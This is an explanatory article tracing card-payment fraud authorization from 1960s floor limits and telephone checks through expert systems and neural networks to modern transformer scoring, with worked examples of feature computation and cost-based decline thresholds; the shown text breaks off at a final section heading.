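Before fraud scores existed, card issuers chose which payments a person should examine by amount. In the United States in the 1960s, a merchant could accept a card without asking for authorization if the purchase was within the merchant's floor limit. An employee approved or declined larger purchases by telephone. Computers took over these decisions between about 1970 and the early 1990s. Companies built the first systems mainly for speed. In the late 1980s American Express automated harder cases to control costs, and in the 1990s issuers adopted neural networks to reduce fraud losses.

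### Floor limits and the merchant's call

The term "floor limit" comes from department stores, where staff on the shop floor could approve a credit purchase up to a certain amount and had to telephone the finance department about anything larger. Bank of America applied the same rule to BankAmericard, the card it launched in California in 1958, which later became Visa. By 1968 the typical limit for a general merchant was $50, worth more than $400 today, or $100 if the card had a star on the front. Airlines and hotels had higher limits.

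For a purchase above the limit, authorization worked as follows:

1. The merchant telephoned the acquirer's authorization center and read out the details of the card and the purchase.
2. An operator used the first four digits of the card number to tell whether the same bank had issued the card.
3. If it had, the operator looked for the number in a printed list of stolen and blocked cards. The operator then found the customer's page in a large binder of accounts and checked a handwritten list of approvals given since the last printing.
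4. If another bank had issued the card, the operator put the merchant on hold and telephoned or telexed that bank, where a second operator did the same search.
5. If all was well, the merchant received an authorization code and wrote it on the sales slip.

The average authorization took 5 to 20 minutes, according to estimates from the period, depending on how soon the merchant got through and how quickly one bank could reach the other. A lower figure, from 1973, is 4 to 5 minutes for a purchase involving two banks. Chuck Russell, later Visa's chief executive, recalled that a $35 purchase could take 15 to 20 minutes and that such waits were unpopular at the point of sale.

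Dialing, waiting and turning pages took up much of that time. Two banks in Seattle and Tacoma, which often handled each other's customers, avoided the dialing by calling each other in the morning and leaving the line open. Their operators then settled each case over a speakerphone.

Banks did not check every purchase by telephone because the labor and calls would have cost more than the bank earned on a small sale, and the delay would have driven customers back to cash or checks. Both problems existed even when the whole BankAmericard system handled only about $459 million of sales a year.

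Criminals soon learned the floor limits and made many purchases just below them. A thief who took a new card from the mail could use it for a week or more before the issuer saw the first sales slip. The delay in getting approval by telephone also weakened the checks on larger purchases, because merchants avoided calling. Some encouraged customers to pay by cash or check. Others judged the customer by appearance and accepted the card without calling, or copied an authorization code from an earlier sale.

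### From minutes to seconds

By the early 1970s the card industry blamed the delay on employees making decisions by hand and on the second call needed when a purchase involved two banks. The computer systems that followed were immediately aimed at speed, but the industry also expected savings. One of its leaders argued in 1971 that better authorization could bring in more card business, reduce fraud and credit losses, and lower operating costs.

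| Method | Year | Average time | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls involving two banks | Before 1973 | 4 to 5 minutes | Issuer's employee |
| National Data Corporation, by telephone | By 1971 | 22 seconds | Computer |
| Omniswitch, with terminals in shops | 1971 | 15 seconds | Issuer's computer |
| National Data Corporation, with terminals in shops | 1971 | 7 seconds | Computer |
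| BASE, issuer using a terminal | 1973 | About 90 seconds | Issuer's employee |
| BASE, issuer's computer connected directly | 1973 | 56 seconds | Issuer's computer |

At National Data Corporation, a processing company in Atlanta, telephone operators typed in what the merchant told them, and a central computer made the decision using rules that each issuer had chosen. The 22-second average covered only cards from issuers that used the company's service, so it did not include a call to another bank.

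The computer was faster partly because it checked less than the employee it replaced. An operator with a binder could see a customer's balance, credit limit and payment history. Most of National Data Corporation's clients had the computer check only whether the card number was on a list of bad accounts, although some also had it check the remaining credit and the past seven days of purchases.

Omniswitch began in 1970 as a single telephone contact for New York merchants that accepted Master Charge, now Mastercard. It sent each request to the computer of the bank that held the customer's account. When Omniswitch tested shop terminals in 1971, the 15-second answers were almost too fast for merchants, so it added a delay to give them time to react.

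Shorter calls also required fewer operators. Omniswitch's center took up to 2,500 merchant calls an hour in 1971. If each call had taken an operator five minutes, the center would have needed about 208 operators at once. At 22 seconds per call, as at National Data Corporation, it would have needed about 15. Terminals eliminated the need for an operator, but at $500 to $1,000 each they made sense only for larger merchants.

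#### BASE

In 1973 the association of banks that later became Visa opened BASE, a computer network connecting 76 authorization centers and processors across the United States. Its purpose was to speed up purchases involving two banks and to reduce fraud by making lower floor limits possible.

An issuer could use BASE without automating its decisions. An acquirer's operator typed the request into a terminal, and it appeared on another terminal at the issuer. Many issuers received so few requests that nobody was watching the screen, so the association persuaded the terminal manufacturer to add a bell. An employee who heard it went to the terminal, looked up the account on a computer or in printed reports, and typed the answer.

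This took about 90 seconds on average, compared with 56 seconds when the issuer's computer answered directly. Replacing the second telephone call saved roughly two and a half to three and a half minutes, and removing the issuer's employee saved about another half minute. This rough comparison suggests that most of the old delay came from how banks communicated rather than from the time a person needed to decide. Only four banks had direct computer connections when BASE opened, so most issuers still had a person answer.

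### Thresholds of indifference

Getting an answer in 56 seconds made cards a practical alternative to cash and checks, though it seems slow now. A historian of Visa has explained this with "thresholds of indifference." Once a system is fast enough for its users, further speed makes little difference to whether they choose it. The threshold varies between groups and tends to rise as people grow used to faster service. Competitors may also try to convince customers to expect more.

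Omniswitch's added delay fits this idea, since its merchants had no use for a faster answer. But the idea is an interpretation of events, and it does not establish how many seconds shoppers would accept.

If this is right, the time limit for approving a purchase has become stricter. In 1973 an employee with the account on a screen could answer in about the time customers would tolerate, but today's deadlines are much shorter, too short for a person to meet. Computers met the earlier deadline and also helped create the expectation of an almost immediate answer.

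Automation increased the number of decisions as well. BASE did not abolish floor limits, and in 1973 most purchases still needed no authorization. A bank in Columbus, Ohio, had installed terminals at 29 merchant locations in October 1971 and used a computer to authorize every purchase there, whatever the amount. Floor limits disappeared more widely only after merchants adopted cheap terminals that worked over ordinary telephone lines. American issuers therefore did not check every card purchase until computers could do it.

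### A computer that could approve but not decline

In early 1971, Credit Systems Incorporated, which processed card payments for banks in Missouri, Kansas, Illinois and Kentucky, began a service that automated most authorizations. The company promoted the service for its speed. The merchant entered the purchase on a touch-tone telephone, and a computer compared it with the issuer's records. If the computer could approve the purchase, the merchant heard a recorded message. The computer never declined purchases itself. When it could not approve one, the system transferred the call to an employee, who studied the account on a screen and made the final decision.

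News coverage at the time gave no reason for this choice. The same historian suggests two possible reasons, both conjecture. A refusal embarrasses a genuine customer and damages their confidence in the card, so the company may have wanted a person to check it first. Or people may have found it improper for a recording to turn a customer down.

The arrangement spared staff the routine approvals, but customers in doubtful cases still had to wait, and the cost depended on how many cases the computer passed on. Omniswitch similarly let an issuer's computer approve a purchase, refuse it or refer it to the issuer's staff.

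### American Express automates the doubtful cases

By the late 1980s, American Express's main computer handled most purchases on its own cards and referred the rest to employees called authorizers. The company then built a second system, Authorizer's Assistant, to take over many of the referred cases.

Kingston (1989) wrote in *Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that the company typically needed a person's approval when a cardholder had not yet paid any previous charges, or when the size or frequency of purchases suggested fraud. Time's *Technology* gave the example of a $5,000 Oriental rug bought by someone who usually spent carefully. The purchase might be genuine or part of a spending spree that the cardholder could not pay for. Authorizers were therefore judging credit risk as well as fraud.

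Authorizer's Assistant was an expert system, a program that applies rules based on the knowledge of experienced staff. It gathered information about the cardholder's past purchases and other circumstances. It settled cases automatically when it could and sent the rest to an authorizer with a recommendation and the reasons for it. It could also suggest polite questions for the authorizer to ask the cardholder by telephone.

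The first prototype had 520 rules, and the number later grew to more than 1,000, according to a Computerworld article quoted in Wiseman's *Authorization Assistance* (2003). By 2001 the core program had over 3,000 rules and the whole system about 35,000, the American Express director in charge told Hernandez for *American Express Authorizer's Assistant* (2001). The director said the system had run continuously since the last quarter of 1988. In *The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992), American Express staff and a software supplier dated its use throughout the United States to November 1989.

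#### Cost and consistency

Dzierzanowski and colleagues expected such systems to help the business grow while controlling expenses, to shorten training, and to make service more consistent. They identified three broad uses, including "referral reduction", which let software make decisions that would otherwise go to an employee.

*AI at AmEx*, in Dr. Dobb's, reported that Authorizer's Assistant did the work of 700 authorizers and that estimates of the savings ran to tens of millions of dollars. The Computerworld article gave the savings as an annual figure. Savings of $20 million a year would be about $28,600 for each of the 700 jobs, so wages and office costs could account for much of the total. The figure of 700 describes an amount of work, though, and does not show how many people lost their jobs. The Los Angeles Times reviewer of *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), a book that covered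 the American Express system, complained that it gave displaced workers only one vague paragraph.

According to the same review, the system could also reach a complex decision within a second. That speed mattered to a customer waiting in a shop, but most American Express customers already got their answer from the main computer. The remaining expense was the staff who handled the exceptions.

#### Was it more accurate than people?

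Kingston reported that the system authorized 96.5 percent of transactions correctly in tests before its introduction, compared with an average of 85 percent for human authorizers. At those rates, the system would make 35 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and human authorizers would make 150.

Kingston did not give the number of test cases or, more importantly, explain how anyone decided which answers were correct. If the judges were the experts whose knowledge went into the rules, the test measured how well the system agreed with those experts, and ordinary authorizers were bound to look worse. If the test used later events, such as whether the customer paid the bill, it could not easily assess refusals, because nobody knows whether a customer would have paid for a purchase that never happened. The two percentages also combine wrong approvals with wrong refusals, which can have very different costs.

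Kingston noted that the system lacked common sense. It could not draw conclusions from the name of a shop or restaurant, or allow for a cardholder who explained that his wife had just had a premature baby in the middle of winter. An authorizer might see at once why that customer was spending unusually. A system with a higher average score can still make worse decisions in cases like these. Passing such cases to a person helps only if the system detects that it cannot resolve them.

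### Falcon and the decline of the referral

In the early 1990s, the pressure came from fraud losses. Criminals had learned to imitate the physical security features of cards, and Horan (2014), in *Evolution of Fraud Analytics*, attributes the creation of Falcon to the resulting rise in counterfeit transactions. HNC Software, which FICO later acquired, introduced Falcon in September 1992.

Falcon used a neural network, a model that learns from past payments which combinations of features tend to accompany fraud, so its designers did not have to write a rule for every suspicious pattern. Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues described the method in their patent *Fraud detection using predictive modeling*, first filed that same month. According to the summary of the European version, *Fraud Detection Using Predictive Modelling* (1997), the system could also supply reason codes, which show how much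 different factors contributed to a result.

The network needed more examples of fraud than a single bank was likely to have. A small group of banks therefore pooled their data under HNC's leadership, according to Machine Learning Times. The publication put fraud at almost 1 percent of card transactions at the time.

Falcon ran on the issuer's computers and estimated the probability that each authorization was fraudulent by comparing it with the cardholder's usual purchases and recent fraud trends. Visa and HNC described it this way in an August 1993 press release, which Strickland (1993) circulated as *Visa, HNC Inc. develop neural network as a weapon to fight fraud*. They also announced a system that would give every authorization on Visa's network a risk score based partly on the merchant. Their stated aim was to reduce fraud losses by helping issuers make better-informed decisions, not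 to save time, although Falcon had to work in real time.

By the late 1990s, 16 of the world's 25 largest credit card issuers used Falcon, American Banker reported in *Card Briefs*. American Express also moved toward models that learned from data. Ash Gupta, who led its credit risk management, said these models were far more accurate than the hand-written rules of the 1980s and 1990s, according to Harvard's *Fighting Fraud with Machine Learning at American Express*. Gupta also valued how quickly the company could retrain them.

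Human judgment remained useful after fraud scoring was introduced. FICO explained in *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* that it developed scoring partly to help analysts act on the transactions most likely to be fraudulent. Falcon gave analysts reasons along with the scores. They could use both during a sale, but also afterward, without keeping a merchant on the telephone. Visa now forbids referrals, which were once the normal way to handle a doubtful purchase.

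## How a fraud score is computed in milliseconds

Falcon compared each purchase with the cardholder's usual ones, and current systems still do. They can do this in milliseconds because they summarize the earlier purchases before the next one arrives. When a shopper taps a card to pay $80 for groceries, the system looks up a short summary of the card's history, adds the details of the new payment, and runs a model trained in advance.

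### From request to score

Engineers call the stored summary a profile. A typical system works as follows:

1. It keeps a profile of each card and each merchant. Branco, Abreu and colleagues (2020), in *Interleaved Sequence RNNs for Fraud Detection*, give examples such as the number of payments on a card in the last 24 hours and the number of different cards used at a terminal in the last hour.
2. After each payment, it updates the profiles of the card and the merchant.
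3. When a new request arrives, it fetches both profiles.
4. It combines them with the new payment. The $80 might become "1.4 times this card's average purchase, 35 minutes after the last one."
5. The trained model turns these values, known as features, into a fraud score.
6. The system returns the score, often with reason codes for the features that raised it most.

*FeatInsight* (2025) describes a bank with about 500 million card records and 4.5 million transactions a day, whose staff designed more than 784 features for fraud detection. The software it describes keeps running totals in memory, so it can add a new payment without recounting the old ones. Visa (2024) says Visa Advanced Authorization examines more than 500 attributes and two years of account history.

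Features that change slowly can be prepared much further ahead. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) suggests computing some of them once a month and storing the results for each card, so that only the lookup takes time during a payment. Links between accounts can also be computed in advance, such as the night before, because searching a whole network of accounts during a payment would be slow. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Wants Banks to Hunt Fraud Rings, Not Just Bad Charges* (2026) describes a $47 gas station purchase that looks normal until the system finds the same phone in 60 other disputed charges.

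Fetching the history can take as long as running the model. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores card payments for merchants using Ant International, a payments group. The whole process is limited to 250 milliseconds. Fetching the histories of the user, card and device typically takes 50 to 60 milliseconds, and running the model takes 47 on average. At the fraud detection firm Feedzai, Branco and colleagues avoided most of the fetching time by storing each card's history on the same machine as the scoring software, where reading it took 0.01 milliseconds on average.

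Reason codes take extra time to compute. One way to produce them is to replace each feature in turn with a typical value and score the payment again. If changing "six payments in the last hour" to "one" halves the score, that feature belongs near the top of the list of reasons. With 400 features, this takes 400 more runs of the model, so explaining only the payments that need it saves time. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a money-laundering detection system with a 200-millisecond limit, explained only the 98 payments out of 2,000 that raised an alert.

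### A count that fades

A sudden burst of payments is a common sign of a stolen card. To detect one, the system could store the time of every payment and count the recent ones, but a fading count needs much less storage. With a half-life of one hour, each payment counts as 1 when it happens, one half an hour later, and one quarter after two hours. The update is:

new count = 1 + old count × 2^(−minutes since last payment / 60)

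Suppose a card with no recent payments makes three purchases ten minutes apart, another an hour later, and one more the next day:

| Time of payment | Old count after fading | New count |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 12:10 | 0.89 | 1.89 |
| 12:20 | 1.68 | 2.68 |
| 13:20 | 1.34 | 2.34 |
| 13:20 the next day | Almost 0 | 1.00 |

The system stores only the count and the time of the last payment, however long the card's history. The count stays at about 1 for a card used once a day and climbs toward 9.2 for a card used every ten minutes. Replacing the 1 in the formula with the payment amount gives a fading total of spending. Dividing that total by the count gives an average payment weighted toward recent purchases.

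A fading count, in which each payment counts for less as it ages, cannot enforce a rule about an exact period, such as the one in *Railgun* (2020) that blocks a card after more than four payments in five minutes. A payment made just under five minutes ago has almost the same weight as one made just over five minutes ago, although the rule should count only the first. To apply the rule exactly, the system must store each payment until it falls outside the five minutes.

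Some systems save computation by moving the five-minute window forward in jumps, but criminals can exploit this. Suppose a new window starts every minute, and a thief pays at 12:00:30, 12:02, 12:03, 12:04 and 12:05:20. All five payments fall within 4 minutes and 50 seconds, but the window from 12:00 to 12:05 contains only the first four, and the window from 12:01 to 12:06 contains only the last four. A rule that flags five payments in five minutes would therefore miss them.

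#### Updating the profiles of busy merchants

Updating a profile means reading it from storage, changing it and writing it back. For busy merchants, this uses a lot of computing resources. *Decoupling Inference from State Updates in Low-Latency Feature Engines via Probabilistic Thinning* (Peres, Perez and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 4 percent of merchants in one dataset accounted for nearly 80 percent of transactions.

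Peres and colleagues propose scoring every payment but saving only some of them to the profile. If the system saves a random tenth of a busy merchant's payments, it adds 10 to the count for each one it saves, so a thousand payments still add 1,000 on average. The count becomes less precise, but the error matters little for a merchant with thousands of payments. A rarely used card doesn't need this shortcut, so the system saves nearly all its payments. In their experiments, leaving out up to 90 percent of updates did not make the models less useful.

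A profile may also be slightly out of date because the latest payments have not reached it. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this delay at Revolut, a financial app company, by hiding the most recent events from a fraud model. The hidden period was longer than 99.9 percent of observed delays. Neither the share of fraud the model caught nor the accuracy of its warnings fell by more than 0.2 percent.

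### Rules, trees and recurrent networks

The simplest way to turn features into a decision is a rule written by a person, such as "flag a purchase over $500 on a card issued today." Staff can add a rule as soon as they notice a new kind of fraud, without waiting for enough examples to train a model. According to Mastercard's *AI-powered decision management is key for the security of global payment ecosystems*, the company's platform runs thousands of rules in tens of milliseconds and scores each transaction with several models at once. One of its products lets customers make more than 450 rule changes a week.

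Rules become hard to manage when they must combine many weak signs of fraud. A boosted decision tree model combines them by adding up the results of many small trees, each of which applies a few yes-or-no tests. Training builds the trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors.

Suppose there is one fraud for every 7,000 genuine payments. For a particular payment, one tree multiplies the odds of fraud by 7 because of an unusual burst of purchases, another multiplies them by 4 because the device is new, and a third doubles them because the country is unfamiliar. The odds are now 56 times higher, or 1 to 125, so the payment is far more suspicious than average but still probably genuine. A real model combines hundreds of trees, some of which lower the odds.

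PYMNTS reported in June 2026 that most banks' fraud systems use boosted trees. One reason is speed. Feedzai's standard setup, which mostly uses tree models, took 2 to 3 milliseconds on average to process a transaction, according to Branco and colleagues. But trees can use only the features that somebody has designed, and designing good ones takes time and expertise.

A recurrent network, the type Visa used for Smarter STIP, summarizes each card's history as a list of numbers called a state. When a payment arrives, the network combines it with the state to produce a score and a new state. This resembles the fading count, except that training determines what information the state keeps and how quickly it fades. Each payment requires the same amount of computation whether the card has made ten payments or ten thousand.

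Branco and colleagues compared such a network with boosted trees that used about 100 profile features. They used one billion transactions from one large European financial institution and four billion from another. At the first, both models were set so that 15 percent of their warnings were correct, and the network caught 9.7 percentage points more of the fraud cases. It caught only 1.5 points more of the stolen money, about €1 million, so many of the additional frauds were probably small. At the second, where each model could flag 5,000 cards a day, the network caught 3.2 points more of the fraud cases and about €8 million more of the stolen money.

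The recurrent network took 4.06 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than the tree setup. Its slowest responses matter more than the average because a busy system has many of them. All but one in 100,000 payments took at most 127 milliseconds, within the 200 milliseconds that the firm's strictest customers allowed.

#### Decision Intelligence Pro

Press reports at the launch of Mastercard's Decision Intelligence Pro described it as a recurrent network that uses the places where a cardholder has shopped to judge whether a new merchant fits the pattern. For example, someone who buys hiking boots and train tickets may naturally go on to buy from a camping shop they have never used, and a rule that flagged every new merchant would wrongly flag that purchase. In its 2024 announcement, Mastercard said the system assesses the relationships between the entities surrounding a transaction and uses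 the result to improve an existing score, but it did not name the type of network.

### Transformers trained on payment histories

Since 2025, several payment companies have published results for transformers, the kind of network behind large language models. A transformer can compare the payments in a card's history directly with one another, so it need not compress that history into a single state after each payment. It learns which earlier payments matter most for judging the new one.

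Companies often train these networks in two stages. The network first learns patterns of ordinary spending by predicting missing or future details of payments, such as the next merchant or amount. This stage requires no record of which payments were fraudulent. Engineers then train the network on known fraud or on another task. A network that can be adapted to several tasks in this way is called a foundation model.

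Payments differ from sentences in ways that made the approach uncertain. Gautam Kedia, who leads applied machine learning at Stripe, told The Stack that payments have language-like patterns and an order in time, but fewer distinct "tokens" and less context. The gaps between payments also matter, since ten identical payments in ten seconds are more suspicious than ten in ten days. *FraudTransformer* (Aminian, Wong and colleagues, 2025), from HSBC and several universities, therefore adds a separate component for time to a transformer. The resulting model ranked fraud above genuine payments more accurately than the other models tested.

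#### Visa's two models

*TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a Visa model trained on about six billion transactions by 30 million cardholders. The researchers tested it on a later month than any in the training data, and it scored 111 percent higher than Visa's deployed system at detecting abnormal behavior. When they replaced the model's transformer with either of two kinds of recurrent network, the improvement was only 40 to 44 percent, which suggests that the transformer accounted for much of the gain. They limited each history to 512 payments to keep the computing time predictable.

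The other Visa model, *TransactionGPT* (2025), used 100 million sequences of eight payments for its main test. Its best version detected anomalies 22.5 percent better than Visa's production model. A transformer that saw only the current payment and its features did 7.7 percent better, so the card's history probably accounted for much of the remaining gain. Two simpler versions that used the history without the specially designed features did about 90 percent worse than the production model, so the new networks still need the older work of designing features.

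Visa did not disclose how it calculated either detection score. The 111 percent and 22.5 percent figures are not comparable, because the models were tested differently and may have been compared with different production systems.

#### Revolut, Stripe and Ant International

Revolut trained its PRAGMA model on 24 billion events from 26 million users, including card payments, transfers and activity in the company's app. Ostroukhov and colleagues report that PRAGMA's recall (the share of fraud caught) was 64.7 percent higher than that of Revolut's existing fraud model, and its precision (the share of warnings that are correct) was 16.7 percent higher. These percentages are relative, so a rise in recall from 40 percent to 66 percent would count as an increase of about 65 percent.

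Stripe says it trained its Payments Foundation Model on tens of billions of transactions. Its main published result concerns card testing, in which criminals make small payments to find out which stolen card numbers work. Stripe says the model raised its detection rate for these attacks on large businesses by 64 percent. If that is a relative increase, the earlier rate was at most 61 percent. Stripe did not say how many genuine payments the model flagged or how long it took to score a payment.

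In the most informative test, run at Ant International between June and October 2026, Han and colleagues randomly divided transactions among a new transformer, a regularly retrained boosted tree model and an older neural network. The transformer has about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) but uses only about 1.7 billion of them for each task.

For the first eight weeks the models only scored payments, so the company could see what happened to the ones each model would have flagged. The 0.5 percent of payments that the transformer ranked as riskiest included 29.8 percent of the fraud and other confirmed losses, compared with 7.4 percent for the boosted trees. During the next ten weeks the models made real decisions, and each could intervene in 0.5 percent of payments. Adjusted for differences in dates, the transformer's chargeback rate by value was 26 percent lower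 than the boosted trees' rate.

Ant International's headline figure, a 37.9 percent reduction in losses, is harder to interpret because it covers both periods. The models prevented nothing in the first period, so including it should make the reduction smaller, not larger. The 26 percent figure is a better guide to the effect on card payments, but it comes from a platform that serves merchants, and an issuer with different data might benefit more or less.

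| Model | Training data | Compared with | Reported gain | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREASURE, Yeh and colleagues | About 6 billion transactions | Visa's deployed system | 111% on an undisclosed measure | Not given |
| *TransactionGPT* | 100 million sequences of 8 payments | Visa's production model | 22.5% on an undisclosed measure | 0.27 ms, on a different task |
| PRAGMA, Ostroukhov and colleagues | 24 billion events | Revolut's fraud model | 64.7% more recall, 16.7% more precision | Not given |
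| Antom 3-in-1 Transformer, Han and colleagues | Ant International's payments | Boosted trees | 26% lower chargeback rate in live use | 47 ms on average |
| Payments Foundation Model, Stripe | Tens of billions of transactions | Stripe's earlier models | 64% higher detection of card testing at large businesses | Not given |

### Why training is difficult

Fraud is so rare that a model can be highly accurate without detecting any of it. One of the institutions that Branco and colleagues studied had one fraud for every 7,000 genuine payments, so a program that called every payment genuine would be right 99.99 percent of the time. In *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods*, Wickramanayake, Kapugama Geeganage and colleagues (2020) found that fraud made up between 0.004 and 1.84 percent of transactions, depending on the dataset.

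Engineers often train the model on data with a higher proportion of fraud than real payments have, which makes its scores too high. Suppose the training data has one fraud for every 19 genuine payments, but the real proportion is one to 7,000. The training data then overstates the odds of fraud by a factor of about 368, so a payment scored as 50 percent likely to be fraudulent has a real chance of only about 0.27 percent. The scores can still rank payments well, but an issuer must correct them before using them as probabilities.

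Training can also penalize the model more for mistakes that lose more money, so that it concentrates on expensive fraud. Wickramanayake and colleagues point out that the model may then miss the small test payments that come before a large theft.

Pretraining on ordinary payments reduces the need for examples of fraud. For AlipayHK, a Hong Kong payment service, Han and colleagues had only 732 training examples of confirmed fraud or loss. When a pretrained network used a tenth of the labeled data, the 0.5 percent of payments it ranked riskiest included 28 percent of the bad ones. The same network without pretraining found only 10 percent, even with all the labels. This gap was larger than the considerable variation between training runs.

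#### Fraud changes

Fraudsters also react to the model. In one case that Han and colleagues describe, a fraudster was declined and tried another card from the same device. After a second refusal, the fraudster changed both the card and the device but kept the same internet address. This third attempt came two minutes after the first. A model that has learned to recognize the device will miss the third attempt unless it also checks for the address or for rapid retries at the same merchant.

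Companies retrain their models to keep up, but they learn of fraud late. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that one system blocked only 1 percent of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30 percent within a day. The newest payments are the least reliable training examples because many frauds among them are still labeled genuine.

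A fair test must also use payments made after those in the training data, so Visa and Feedzai tested on a later month. If engineers instead split payments from all months at random, the model can learn about a fraud campaign from June payments and then score well by "predicting" the campaign's earlier payments in May.

#### The outcome of a declined payment

When an issuer declines a payment, nobody learns whether it would have led to a fraud report. Suppose a model declines every purchase from a new online shop. Some buyers may be genuine, but the issuer's records will contain no successful purchases to show this. The next model trained on those records can make the same mistake.

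The gap also distorts comparisons. *SR-Fraud* (2026) tests a fraud detection system built on a large language model with 16,140 payments that an earlier system had allowed, including 813 confirmed frauds. The test can show whether the new system finds fraud that the old one missed, but not whether it would catch the fraud that the old one stopped. Replacing the old system based on such a test could let some of that fraud through.

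An issuer can learn whether some of the payments it would normally decline are genuine by approving a small random sample of them. Some will be fraudulent, so this costs money. If the sample contained 10,000 payments averaging $46 and one in ten was fraudulent, the issuer would lose about $46,000 and learn that the other 9,000 payments were genuine. Ant International's first eight weeks of scoring without intervention served a similar purpose.

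### Checking Mastercard's 20 percent

In 2024, Mastercard said "initial modelling" showed that Decision Intelligence Pro raised fraud detection rates by 20 percent on average and by as much as 300 percent in some cases. It also said its own analysis showed that the system cut false positives, genuine payments that it wrongly flags, by more than 85 percent. The announcement gave no data or method for these figures.

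The 20 percent could be a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If the older system caught half of all fraud, the first would bring the rate to 60 percent and the second to 70 percent. A relative increase of 300 percent means four times as much, so it is possible only where the older system caught at most a quarter of the fraud. The largest gains may therefore mostly reflect how poorly the older system worked in those cases.

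To check the average, an outside researcher would need to know which system Mastercard used for comparison and whether it measured fraud by the number of cases or the amount of money. The two systems would also have to flag the same number of genuine payments, because any system can catch more fraud by flagging more payments. The best evidence would come from assigning new payments to the two systems at random and waiting for the fraud reports. Results for each bank would show whether the average reflects a broad improvement or a few very large ones.

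### Could a large language model score the payment?

A small language model could answer in time if it gave only a score. *TransactionGPT* compares Visa's specialized network with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model from 2023. The task was to predict the category of the next merchant, not to detect fraud. Llama 2 took 84.9 milliseconds on one graphics processor, while Visa's network took 0.27 and was slightly more accurate. An answer in 85 milliseconds would use about 4 percent of the two seconds that Stripe allows a business, but it would exceed the 50 milliseconds that Mastercard gives for its own scoring.

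The delay becomes serious if the model writes out its reasoning. At 50 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, a 300-token explanation takes six seconds. That is three times Stripe's limit and too long for routine use under Visa's rules in Europe or the United States.

Cost would be less of an obstacle. If a graphics processor costs $2 an hour and handles one payment at a time, an explanation that takes six seconds to generate would cost about a third of a cent, while a score alone, which takes 85 milliseconds, would cost about one two-hundredth of a cent. The expected fraud loss on an average $46 purchase is about 3 cents, so the explanation would cover its cost if it prevented an additional 11 percent of that loss.

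## How a score becomes an approval or a decline

The issuer's software declines a payment if its fraud score, the estimated chance of fraud, is above a threshold. Staff choose the thresholds and rules in advance. The best threshold depends on the costs of approving a fraudulent payment and of declining a legitimate one. Because fraud is rare, even a well-chosen threshold can block several legitimate payments for every fraudulent one. In the EU and the UK, the law may let a customer ask for a person to reconsider an automatic refusal.

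### The decision rule

The issuer can make two mistakes: approving a fraud or declining a good customer. Let *p* be the chance that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss from approving a fraud, and *G* the cost of declining a genuine payment. The rule follows in three steps:

1. Approving the payment has an expected cost of *p* × *L*.
2. Declining it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *G*.
3. Declining is cheaper when *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*, which is the same as *p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

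If a fraud would cost $100 and a false decline $5, the issuer should decline payments whose chance of fraud is above a threshold of 5/105, or 4.8 percent. It should therefore decline a payment with a 6 percent chance of fraud, although 94 out of 100 such payments are genuine. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of this rule and points out that refusing a large card payment can be rational even when the payment is probably legitimate.

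To apply the rule, an issuer needs the probability that a payment is fraudulent, and a score that only ranks payments by risk doesn't provide it. Suppose an issuer's software gives scores from 1 to 999. The issuer checks 1,000 past payments that scored about 900 and finds that 50 were fraudulent. A score of 900 then means a 5 percent chance of fraud, just above the threshold. The issuer has to repeat this check as fraud changes, because the same score may mean a 2 percent chance a year later.

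An issuer can approve a payment, decline it, or ask the cardholder to confirm it if it seems doubtful. This third option requires a second, lower threshold.

### How the threshold moves with the amount

Larger fraudulent payments usually cause larger losses, so the decline threshold falls as the payment amount rises. How far it falls depends on whether the cost of a false decline also rises.

In Elkan's example of a card issuer, refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2 percent of the amount. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes a fixed cost for investigating each blocked payment and contacting the cardholder, whether or not the payment is fraudulent.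 Its threshold is that cost divided by the payment amount. The table compares both with a fixed $5 cost for each false decline.

| Payment | $5 per false decline | Elkan's costs | Höppner and colleagues' formula, at $10 per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 song | 62.5% | 46.6% | Never decline |
| $46 average purchase | 9.8% | 24.1% | 21.7% |
| $80 of groceries | 5.9% | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| $100 purchase | 4.8% | 15.5% | 10% |
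| $1,000 purchase | 0.5% | 3.8% | 1% |
| $50,000 watch | 0.01% | 2.0% | 0.02% |

For the watch, the highest threshold is 200 times the lowest. Under the $5 assumption, the issuer would decline every payment above about $7,800 that carried the worldwide average risk, including the watch, which is absurd when that risk is only 0.06 percent. A customer refused a $50,000 watch is likely to be more upset than one refused a song, and the issuer loses a much larger fee. Elkan's threshold never falls below about 2 percent because it allows for the fee.

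Researchers disagree about whether to flag every order whose price multiplied by its chance of fraud exceeds a fixed sum. Höppner and colleagues' formula amounts to this method. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026) reject it in *FraudFox*, which describes a system at Amazon that decides whether to pass an order or send it to an investigator. They argue that the method would almost always delay expensive orders from legitimate customers. Both can be right, because the method is correct if each block has a fixed cost but too strict if that cost grows with the price.

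Butler and colleagues' formula includes the merchant's profit margin, the cost of an investigation, and the "friction" of bothering an honest customer. With a 10 percent margin, a $5 investigation and $10 of friction, the merchant should investigate an order for a $500 pair of shoes if the chance of fraud is above 12.7 percent. For a $50 pair, the threshold is 33 percent. The threshold never drops below 10 percent, however expensive the order.

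The loss from approving a small payment can be much larger than the payment itself. A thief may buy a $3 song to test a stolen card. If approval would lead to another $300 of fraud, *L* is $303 instead of $3. When a false decline costs $5, this lowers the threshold from 62.5 percent to 1.6 percent.

### How the threshold moves with who bears the loss

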